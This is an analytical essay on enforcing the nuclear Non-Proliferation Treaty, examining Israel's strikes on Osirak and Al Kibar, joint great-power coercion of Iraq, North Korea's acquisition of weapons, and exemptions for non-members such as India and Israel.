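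With Osirak gone, Iraq turned from plutonium to enriched uranium. It tried several enrichment methods, including electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort isotopes, and gas centrifuges based on technology from West Germany. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected these to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that it would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and three more a year by 1997. The Gulf War interrupted this work in 1991.

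Historians disagree about what the raid interrupted. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty. But Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated, and Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called Hamza a "professional liar". Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, said the weapons programme began only after the raid, which Reiter considers an overstatement.

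Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, comes close to Khadduri's view. She concludes that the raid had mixed effects because it triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to having a weapon. Reiter thinks a weapons effort was already under way and that the raid strengthened Saddam's commitment to it. In both accounts, Saddam wanted the bomb more after the June 1981 raid than before.

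Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait. Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak pushed Iraq into enrichment, where it could not overcome problems of supply and engineering. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, called the raid "just enough of a delay".

Reiter has two main answers. The first is that an intact Osirak would not have given Iraq more material for bombs, because France would probably have noticed any diversion and cut off the fuel. The second is that plutonium from Osirak would not have solved the other problems of building a weapon, such as making the explosive lenses that compress the core, which Iraqi scientists had still not solved by 1991.

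Reiter's second answer is hard to rebut because it holds even if the inspectors had failed. The argument from delay also depends on an event that Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. The delay became permanent because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. By Jafar's and Albright's estimates, he might have had a bomb if he had invaded four or five years later.

### The treaty members' verdict in 1985

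NPT members meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. At the 1985 conference, the first after the raid, they adopted a final declaration by consensus. In it, they expressed deep concern about the attack on a safeguarded reactor and recalled the Council's condemnation, but asked for no further action against Israel. At the 1980 conference, they had failed to agree on any declaration.

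No state left the treaty over Osirak, and the consensus at the 1985 review conference suggests that the raid did not do the diplomatic damage some had feared. But the delegates did not know that Iraq had begun to deceive the inspectors. Iraq had stayed in the treaty after losing a reactor, which looked to them like a sign of the treaty's strength, but Jafar had advised staying in because membership would help to hide the programme.

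### Al Kibar

Syria's reactor stood in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. American intelligence agencies later concluded that North Korea had helped build it (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The IAEA confirmed in a report described by Al-Monitor (2026) that it was a gas-cooled graphite reactor. France had refused to sell Iraq a reactor of the same general type.

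In 2007 Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a nuclear reactor in Syria. Bush refused. He wrote in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would create "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September.

Israel said almost nothing about the raid and did not officially admit to it until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned Israel and that some observers inferred that they secretly welcomed the raid. That may be right, but governments also had little to condemn while Israel was silent and Syria denied losing anything nuclear. The CIA did not publish its evidence that the building was a reactor until April 2008. Israel's silence probably made it easier for Syria's president,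 Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. It also weakened any warning to other governments, at least until they learned what Israel had bombed and why.

Syria obstructed inspectors, so for years they could only suspect that the bombed building was a reactor. In June 2011, the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance for secretly building a reactor and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. Israel had therefore punished the breach almost four years before the Board established it. The raid also destroyed much of the evidence and did not make Syria open its records.

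### What inspectors have found since 2024

Shortly before his fall in 2024, Assad let an IAEA team take samples. Samples from one of three related sites contained many particles of processed natural uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Syria's new government promised the agency unrestricted access in June 2025 and reported discovering a store of nuclear material in July 2026.

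Inspectors in Syria found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). The fuel had been made there. They also visited a store of graphite (Axios, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*, 2026). Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

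These findings support Israel's claim about what it bombed. They also show that the raid did not destroy the reactor fuel, which Assad's government kept for another 17 years and inspectors did not see until August 2026. Because Syria already had the fuel and a supply of graphite, it would not have had to start from nothing if it had found somebody to help it build a second reactor.

Syria seems not to have started a second nuclear effort after the bombing. The only undeclared facilities the IAEA lists are the bombed reactor, the plant that made its fuel and the place that stored the fuel. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations in August 2026, although they were still waiting for the results of environmental samples. A secret second effort remains possible, but it is much less likely now that the government in Damascus has strong reasons to expose its predecessor.

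On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Britain told the meeting that it still wanted to know where the material had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The raid had stopped the reactor, but Syria came back into compliance because Assad's opponents overthrew him and the new government settled the breach.

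### What two wider studies found

In their first study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked beyond the two Israeli raids to examine when states attack nuclear programmes. They compiled every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The plans that were never carried out matter because they are far more varied than the attacks. The United States considered striking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, the Soviet Union considered striking South Africa in the 1970s, and India considered striking Pakistan in the 1980s.

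States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if they had already fought the target, the target was highly autocratic and the two had divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation did not deter them, and concern about international condemnation did not appear to matter. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. They checked the calculation but not the judgement of which plans were serious.

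The finding about condemnation does not fit some individual decisions well. Bush turned Olmert down partly because he feared the reaction, and Fuhrmann himself reports that India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because officials expected that "the international community would condemn us". Condemnation may deter governments that feel less threatened, but not those that feel their survival is at stake.

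If past enmity predicts attacks well, a government deciding whether to comply with the treaty has to consider its relations with its neighbours as well as its obligations. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was under safeguards. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons, but it had not fought a major war with Israel, and Israel left its nuclear plants alone.

In the second study, *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they worked. They found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did less, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important plants were. The attacks that did delay a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is when international law gives an attacker the least support. A government that waits for a better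 legal case will probably have more plants to hit and a smaller chance of destroying the important ones.

### Why so few cases cannot settle the matter

The sixteen attacks provide few separate cases, because most were repeated raids on the same countries. The strikes that Fuhrmann describes on states without nuclear weapons hit only four programmes: those of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Braut-Hegghammer counts just three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme: the Allied campaign against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and the strikes on Osirak in Iraq and Al Kibar in Syria.

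If we count Syria as a success and Iraq as a failure, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 99%, even if we treat the two raids as a random sample of many similar ones. They were not a random sample, because Israel chose targets that it thought it could destroy in a single raid, so we can infer little from these raids about bombing a country with many buried plants. Judging either raid also requires guessing what would have happened without it, and specialists have argued about this for decades in Iraq's case.

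Comparing the two cases helps identify what the effect of a strike depends on. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would delay the whole programme, so reliance on a single facility cannot explain why they responded differently.

Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that the stage of the programme matters. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the production of nuclear material can recover quickly and has more reason to try. When she wrote in 2011, Syria seemed to belong to the first group. The discoveries of 2026 make that view harder to defend, because Syria had made its own fuel and nearly finished a reactor well suited to weapons. Iraq in 1981 had an imported research reactor that foreigners helped to run. If physical progress determined whether a state rebuilds, Syria should have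 been more likely than Iraq to do so.

A better explanation is that Iraq could replace what it lost more easily than Syria could. Iraq had oil money, many scientists and willing foreign suppliers, and it could switch to a method that did not need a reactor. Syria was poorer and had depended on North Korea, whose help was much harder to get again once Israel and the United States knew about it. Al Kibar was also a greater loss than Osirak, which would have been a poor source of plutonium even if Israel had not bombed it.

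Saddam and Assad may also have had different motives to rebuild. Begin boasted of the 1981 raid and promised more, and Saddam was already fighting another enemy, Iran. In 2007 Israel stayed silent, which allowed Assad to pretend that nothing had happened. Public humiliation plausibly made Saddam more determined, but two cases are too few to test this, and he might have reacted the same way to an unannounced raid.

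Saddam also had more time than Assad to rebuild a nuclear programme after being bombed. He had more than nine years between the Osirak raid and the Gulf War. Assad had about three and a half years before the uprising of 2011 turned into a civil war, which left him little money or territory to spare for a reactor. At the end of 1984, three and a half years after the Osirak raid, outsiders knew that Iraq wanted France to rebuild the reactor, which France never did, but they did not know about Iraq's secret weapons programme.

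## Does a threat work better when the major powers make it together?

Israel decided alone to bomb Osirak and Al Kibar, and it threatened only its own enemies. The major powers could instead threaten violators together, with or without a Security Council mandate. In theory, a joint threat should deter violations better, because violators would be more likely to be punished and compliant states would be less likely to be attacked by mistake or out of spite.

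### The argument for joint threats

A government under pressure from one major power can usually turn to another for trade, arms, reactor parts or a Security Council veto, but not if all the major powers make the threat together. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers form a cartel, and that competition between great powers makes a cartel harder to maintain. Iraq turned to West German centrifuge technology in the 1980s, and no cartel stopped it.

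Joint decisions should also protect compliant states, because powers with different friends and enemies must all agree that a state has broken the rules. As an invented example, suppose each of five powers has a 20% chance of wanting to attack a particular compliant state. The chance of an attack is 67% if each power may act alone, but 0.03% if all five must agree. Real governments influence one another, so the true gap would be smaller. In the earlier model's terms, a joint threat can raise *p* while barely changing *q*.

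If governments believe a joint threat, the major powers should seldom have to carry it out. A government that expects to face all of them will back down early or never start a weapons program, so other states will see few attacks that might frighten them.

Pauly accepts that partners make a threat more severe and easier to believe, but the coalition is also a weak point, because the target has to ask whether satisfying one member will satisfy the rest. He calls a member that wants more than the others a potential spoiler. In 1757, for example, a British garrison surrendered Fort William Henry to a French general on agreed terms, but his Native allies, who had fought for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column. A state that complies with a joint threat is safe only if every member of the coalition would stop at the same point, or if the others can restrain any member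 that would not.

Pauly also lists 21 attempts to coerce a government over its nuclear programme. Several states made the threat together in ten of them, and the target gave ground, at least for a time, in eight of those ten. States acting alone succeeded in seven of the other eleven. If joint and single threats worked equally well, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Three of the joint successes involved former Soviet republics that had inherited their weapons, and Pauly counts the 1991 threat against Iraq as the United States acting alone, although it came from the Security Council. The count is only weak evidence that joint threats work better.

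### Collusion between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons while preparing to fight each other. In the 1950s both shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. They soon created the IAEA together to put safeguards on this help, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). In 1977 the Soviet Union joined the United States, Britain and France in pressing South Africa, which made some concessions but later built a small arsenal.

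Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to explain why the superpowers cooperate. The model combines two familiar views of the NPT. One is that the treaty is a grand bargain, which most members keep willingly because they would rather go without the bomb than live among neighbours who all have it. The other is that it is a cartel that the nuclear powers run to keep everyone else out. Coe and Vaynman think each view is incomplete. In their model, some states want the bomb whatever others do, and only coercion by both superpowers will stop them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly.

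Julia Macdonald argues in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that both superpowers have to take part because neither wants to restrain its own allies while the other lets its allies arm. Each superpower also had a selfish motive, since France and China had become harder to manage as they acquired the bomb. Hal Brands, another contributor, points out that a government will give up the bomb more readily if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting one.

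Coe and Vaynman document collusion between the superpowers in negotiating and enforcing the NPT. They find that data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules support their predictions, and they conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. Their account complicates Miller's finding that American sanctions deterred new weapons programmes. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Coe objected that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. If he is right, American sanctions may have worked partly because the Soviet Union was not offering states a way round them.

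The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that troublesome allies were the superpowers' main motive. He thinks Moscow worried chiefly about West Germany, and that the two superpowers drew together because each could now destroy the other. The disagreement matters for whether rivals could collude again, because any leader of an alliance might want to keep its allies from getting the bomb, but a shared fear of one particular country is rarer. Macdonald also asks whether an argument about two superpowers still holds when one carries most of the burden, and whether China will want to collude as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the cooperation that sustained the regime.

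### Iraq disarms

On 3 April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, and the IAEA was to deal with the nuclear programme.

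The threat behind the resolution was severe. Pauly explains that disarmament was a condition of the ceasefire, so a breach would legally restore the state of war. The Council also made lifting sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. Before the war, Iraq had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals.

Saddam at first defied the Council and ordered work on centrifuges to resume, but he soon changed his mind for fear of renewed attack. In the summer of 1991 his government secretly destroyed its remaining weapons. His son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, had advised him to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew.

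Inspectors kept finding more. In September 1991 Iraqi officials blocked a team in a car park to stop it leaving with documents about nuclear weapons work. When inspectors produced evidence, Iraq admitted it had planned a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat. It also let them destroy eight buildings at Al-Atheer, where it had worked on turning nuclear material into a weapon. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. In November 1993, after refusing for two years, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring.

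The joint threat had therefore ended Iraq's weapons programmes, which the raid on Osirak had not done. The powers' unity was not the only cause, because a large army had just defeated Iraq and bombed many of its plants. But without the Council's sanctions and inspectors, Saddam could have gone back to work on centrifuges, as he had started to do.

### The coalition divides over the reward

Paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 allowed the Council to lift sanctions once Iraq had disarmed. The United States and Britain held that this meant complete, verified disarmament, while France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in stages to reward partial compliance. Lifting them required the Council's approval, so the United States could keep them in place by itself with its veto. The veto already makes it hard for the Council to impose a joint punishment, and in Iraq's case it also made the sanctions hard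 to end.

Saddam saw the split and tried to widen it. In October 1994 he moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions, but the coalition held together and he backed down. The next year the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine. Saddam at first refused and threatened to stop cooperating with inspectors unless sanctions ended completely.

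American officials then made clear that Iraq might gain nothing by complying. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, called for a new government in Baghdad and rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing Saddam's government official policy. Cramer, Hahn and colleagues describe a wider policy of containment in *Policy Roundtable II 1* that also included no-fly zones and occasional air strikes.

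Saddam was supposed to get relief from sanctions in return for disarming. If the sanctions were going to last until he lost power, he would suffer the same punishment whether he complied or not, and *p* − *q* in the earlier model would be close to zero. He told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". This remark is unusually good evidence of how the target of a threat understood it, because it comes from recordings of his meetings that American forces captured in 2003.

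Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998. It agreed to resume in November, when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, but soon stopped again. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British aircraft and missiles struck Iraq for four days. The attack was meant to enforce inspections, but it ended them, and the inspectors did not return for almost four years.

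Some analysts argue that the threat was too weak. The recordings partly support this view, because Saddam and one of his vice-presidents agreed in 1998 that the United States was unlikely to launch a full-scale war. But they expected bombing, and Saddam accepted it. A more believable threat of invasion might have kept the inspectors in, but it would not have given him reason to think that cooperation would ever bring relief.

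### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020), Iraq had to choose throughout these years between further admissions and continued denial, and either one made the Council less likely to lift sanctions.

War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* recounts that Saddam's government also failed to preserve documents that could have proved to inspectors that it had destroyed everything in 1991. Inspectors work partly by adding up what a country made and imported, subtracting what it used or destroyed, and asking where the rest is. In that calculation, weapons destroyed without witnesses or records look the same as hidden weapons.

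Full disclosure seemed dangerous too. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. New revelations would also embarrass France and Russia, which were arguing for Iraq in the Council. Pauly reports that Iraq hid papers about the destruction of its missile propellant because they showed that it had learned to make an ingredient itself. A full list of former weapons sites could serve as a target list, and later requests for access extended to the organisation that protected Saddam. His subordinates also feared that even a disclosure he had authorised would anger him.

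In August 1995 Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials assumed he would tell the inspectors everything, so they packed boxes with documents from the weapons programmes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Iraq now admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and that after invading Kuwait it had tried to build a nuclear weapon within six months.

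The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, inspectors and American officials concluded instead that Iraq was good at lying and told the truth only when caught. Iraqi officials added to the suspicion by acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered them to cooperate fully, according to the Belfer Center's notice for Braut-Hegghammer's seminar, *Cheater's Dilemma*.

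Braut-Hegghammer puts much of the blame on disorder inside the Iraqi government. Pauly thinks the powers threatening Iraq deserve more of it, because they did not recognise Iraq's fear of disclosure or convince it that honesty would bring relief. The timing of Iraq's admissions supports his view, since they usually came when Iraqi leaders believed the other side already knew. After the invasion, many people preferred the explanation that Saddam wanted Iran and Israel to think he still had the weapons. Pauly found no new evidence for this in the Iraqi records.

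### The inspectors return, and the United States invades

The Council united again in November 2002 and unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which restarted inspections and threatened Iraq with "serious consequences" if it refused to comply, as *Why Was There Ever An American Occupation of Iraq?* (Orton, 2019) recounts. American forces were already preparing for war, and inspectors were back in Iraq by the end of the month. Hans Blix, who led the new UN inspection body, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people for the inspectors to interview.

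Pauly admits that his theory fails here, since Saddam let the inspectors back in despite having little reason to think it would save him. Their return is the strongest evidence from Iraq that a united threat works better. Sanctions and the 1998 strikes had not brought them back, but the prospect of invasion and a unanimous Security Council resolution did. Because the two came together, their effects can't be separated.

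But President George W. Bush had probably decided on war already. He told an interviewer in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 he said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. The preparations added to the pressure, because the Pentagon advised that troops could not stay at high readiness in the region through the summer. This gave the threat a deadline unrelated to the inspectors' progress. An Iraqi official told Blix that war was coming whatever either of them did.

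Inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by 30 km and began dismantling them. France, Russia and China opposed an invasion, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

Historians still disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which stresses the wish to keep and extend American power. Better proof of disarmament might have prevented the war if the security school is right, but if the hegemony school is right, the United States would have invaded even if Saddam had opened every file. Iraq had cheated on the treaty for a decade and obstructed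 inspectors for most of another, so it was not a model member attacked without cause. But it had given up its weapons before the invasion, and the United States still overthrew its government.

### Vetoes, delay and one rule for the powerful

Requiring all the major powers to agree before acting protects violators as well as compliant states. If each of five powers is 90% likely to support action against a real violator, and they decide independently, all five will agree 59% of the time. At 70% each, that falls to 17%. A violator that is friendly with one of the powers may face no action at all. Failure to act in one case could also weaken compliance elsewhere, because Kaplow (2014) finds in data on violations of the nonproliferation regime that the regime's track record influences whether states comply.

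Defenders of joint threats can answer that the powers need not go through the Security Council. During the Cold War, each superpower could put pressure on its own clients without a Council vote. The powers can also agree in advance on how a punishment starts. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let a single participant bring back UN sanctions despite a veto. That works for sanctions, but a great power is unlikely to give up its veto over the use of force. Iraq's experience suggests that the powers should also agree on how a punishment ends. If sanctions expired unless the Council voted to renew them, one member could not single-handedly keep them on a state that had complied.

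Delay is a more serious objection when a programme is moving fast, because a government can finish a weapon while diplomats negotiate. It matters much less when inspectors are in the country and can monitor the programme. In early 2003 another six months of inspections would have been expensive and uncomfortable for the American army, but Iraq had no weapons to finish. Where a state has thrown the inspectors out, the powers could save time by agreeing beforehand on the penalty for each act. The American sanctions laws that Miller studied set penalties in advance. Governments tend to resist such commitments because they want to judge each case as it comes.

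The powers that make a joint threat exempt themselves from it, since they keep their own nuclear weapons and can veto Council action against themselves. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, most states comply because they would rather live in a region without nuclear weapons, not out of respect for the great powers, and they get that benefit even if the states enforcing the rule are hypocrites. I find this a convincing reply about the five powers' own arsenals, which existed before the treaty did. It is much less convincing when one of the five protects a friend that is building a bomb, because the friend's neighbours then lose the security that made compliance worthwhile.

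## Does leaving some violators alone undermine the rule?

In the winter of 2002–2003 North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT and reopened the site where it made plutonium. Nobody attacked it, but in March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons programme left. A government comparing the two cases might conclude that the use of force depends on something other than whether a state has broken the rules.

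States have escaped punishment over nuclear weapons because they could do too much damage in return, had a powerful ally, never joined the treaty, or broke it in ways that the IAEA's Board considered minor. Sparing a violator because it can retaliate or has a powerful ally is selective enforcement, since neither has anything to do with the violation. Sparing a non-member or a minor offender follows from the rules, as a treaty binds only its members and a fair penalty depends on how serious the breach is. In practice these reasons overlap. Israel never joined and has American support, while South Korea committed a small breach and is an American ally, so outsiders cannot easily tell which reason counted.

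### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. The Soviet Union was widely reported to have made joining a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997). The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years. In that time it started up a small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon and began building a plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

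Inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested the country had more. They asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste. North Korea refused, and refused again in February 1993 when the agency demanded a special inspection. In March it announced it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still limited what inspectors could do. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the reactor in a way that stopped them from working out the fuel's history. The fuel rods contained enough plutonium for about six bombs.

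American officials had considered using force against North Korea before. Even Dick Cheney, defense secretary under the first President Bush, rejected it, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2017). In 1994 William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, had the Pentagon plan a strike on Yongbyon with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, recalled in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that the planners were confident they could bury the plutonium under the collapsed reactor without releasing a radioactive plume, and that they expected the strike to set North Korea's nuclear program back many years.

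They dropped the plan because of the war that would follow. North Korea had artillery and missiles that could hit Seoul, and a large army just across the border. Carter thought the United States and its allies would win quickly, but that fighting in Seoul's crowded suburbs could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. Perry gave the same reason in the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), and still thought he had been right. The American threat had been serious. Perry told reporters that the United States had often said since then that it would not permit a North Korean bomb, "but then we really meant it" (Philstar, 2017).

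In 1994, when North Korea had at most enough separated plutonium for one or two bombs, its conventional weapons and Seoul's closeness to the border protected it from attack. Many people nonetheless cite the country as proof that nuclear weapons keep attackers away. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime*, for instance, credits the arsenal with shielding the government from forced regime change, which may well be true now.

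Former President Jimmy Carter visited North Korea in June 1994 and calmed the crisis. In the Agreed Framework of 21 October, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium plants and eventually dismantle them. The United States promised to arrange new reactors less suited to making weapons, and to supply heavy fuel oil in the meantime. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years. Without the freeze, Ashton Carter estimated, North Korea could have had plutonium for about 50 bombs by 2003.

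The deal put off the question of what North Korea had done before. Critics could fairly call this rewarding a violator. But the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argued that punishing past breaches was more likely to prompt proliferation than to prevent it, because cutting off trade would give North Korea good reason to build weapons. The freeze supports this argument for plutonium at Yongbyon, but the agreement did not provide for regular inspections elsewhere, and North Korea secretly started work on enriching uranium.

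In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to the enrichment programme. The fuel oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and ordered the inspectors out. It declared that its withdrawal from the NPT took effect on 11 January 2003. Neither the treaty's members nor the Security Council has ever agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. By then President George W. Bush had put North Korea in an "axis of evil" and told a journalist that he loathed its leader. Carter warned that such statements risked convincing North Korea that it would face American hostility whether or not it built weapons. If North Korea believed this, *q* in the earlier model would be as high as *p*, and no threat could make compliance the better choice.

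The Board referred the case to the Council again in February 2003, and in April the Council expressed its "concern". North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council adopted its first sanctions on North Korea under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, more than 13 years after the first non-compliance finding. North Korea shut Yongbyon again in 2007 under a new deal, but expelled the inspectors for good in 2009. It has tested six weapons, most recently in 2017.

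Estimates of North Korea's arsenal vary widely. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts it at about 60 assembled warheads, with material for at least 30 more. In August 2026 President Trump said 57, and South Korea's defence minister said the usual range was 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). The minister later said his figure came from a private institute (Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026)). The highest estimate, 150, comes from a think tank and is reported in Jung's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025). The estimates probably differ partly over whether to count material not yet made into weapons. If North Korea used all the material in SIPRI's estimate, it would have at least 90 warheads, which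 is within the minister's range. The total is still growing. In November 2026 the IAEA reported further expansion at Yongbyon, and Kim Jong Un called for more tactical weapons (Anews' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026)).

### The reward for finishing quickly

Plutonium is easiest to destroy while it is still in a reactor or in spent fuel at a known site. Carter and Perry warned during the second crisis that once North Korea had extracted it, the plutonium "could be moved anywhere" and would be much harder to find. A government that expects attackers to give up once it has extracted its plutonium has a strong reason to do so quickly.

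Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of being attacked and stopped each year it is exposed. The total risk is 41% over five years but only 19% over two. With the values used earlier for the weapon and for an attack (*B* = 5, *C* = 10, and a 2% risk for compliant states), a government that needs five years should comply, and one that needs two should cheat. The same threat therefore deters states that are a long way from a weapon more than it deters hedgers, the states most likely to be thinking about one.

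After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to build a bomb within six months. North Korea is a less clear example of rushing. It rushed in May 1994 and again around the turn of 2003, when American forces were preparing to fight Iraq, but it accepted an eight-year freeze in between. Its first test came almost 21 years after it joined the treaty. A freeze with inspectors on site reduces the incentive to rush, because the state cannot work through the most critical months unseen.

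### The states that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed the NPT. They could join only by giving up their weapons, because the treaty recognises only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. They have broken no NPT obligation, so leaving them alone is not selective enforcement of the treaty. Other governments can still act against their weapons outside the treaty, as the United States did when it imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan under its own laws after both tested weapons in 1998. It lifted most of those sanctions in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

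The more serious problem is that outsiders can obtain the benefits members joined to get. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group required non-nuclear buyers of reactors and fuel to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. It exempted India in September 2008 at the urging of the United States. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on tests. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption but did not get one.

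The suppliers broke no law, since they can change their own guidelines by consensus. But in 1995 the NPT's members had agreed that new supply deals should require full safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and India offered neither. The deal did bring more reactors under inspection, as its supporters said. It also gave a nuclear-armed state the trade that other states had given up nuclear weapons to obtain. But the exemption probably tempted few members to leave the treaty. A member that wanted India's position would first have to withdraw, build a bomb, and hope to become as valuable a partner to the United States as India was.

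In Israel's case, political protection matters more than trade. Israel had built an undeclared nuclear arsenal by the late 1960s, but it was not breaking the treaty because it had not joined. At the treaty's 2015 review conference, the United States, Britain and Canada chose to protect it from pressure to join. A participant recalled in Asia Times that they blocked the final document because it called for a disarmament conference that Israel would be asked to attend.

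### South Korea's experiments

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about nuclear work that it should have declared years before. Its scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium in several experiments. In 2000 they used lasers to produce 0.2 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 10%, and the research institute hid this from its own ministry until June 2004 (Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*). The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* reported that some of the uranium was close to bomb grade and that the IAEA's Board might have to refer the case to the Security Council.

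In a 2004 statement published by the IAEA, the agency's Board called South Korea's failure to report its nuclear experiments a matter of "serious concern", but added that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had taken corrective action. *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009), by the journalist Gareth Porter, compares this with the treatment of Iran, on which the agency issued a report in the same week. South Korea had used 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal in its secret enrichment experiments and Iran had used 8 kg of natural uranium in similar ones, yet the agency went on investigating Iran indefinitely.

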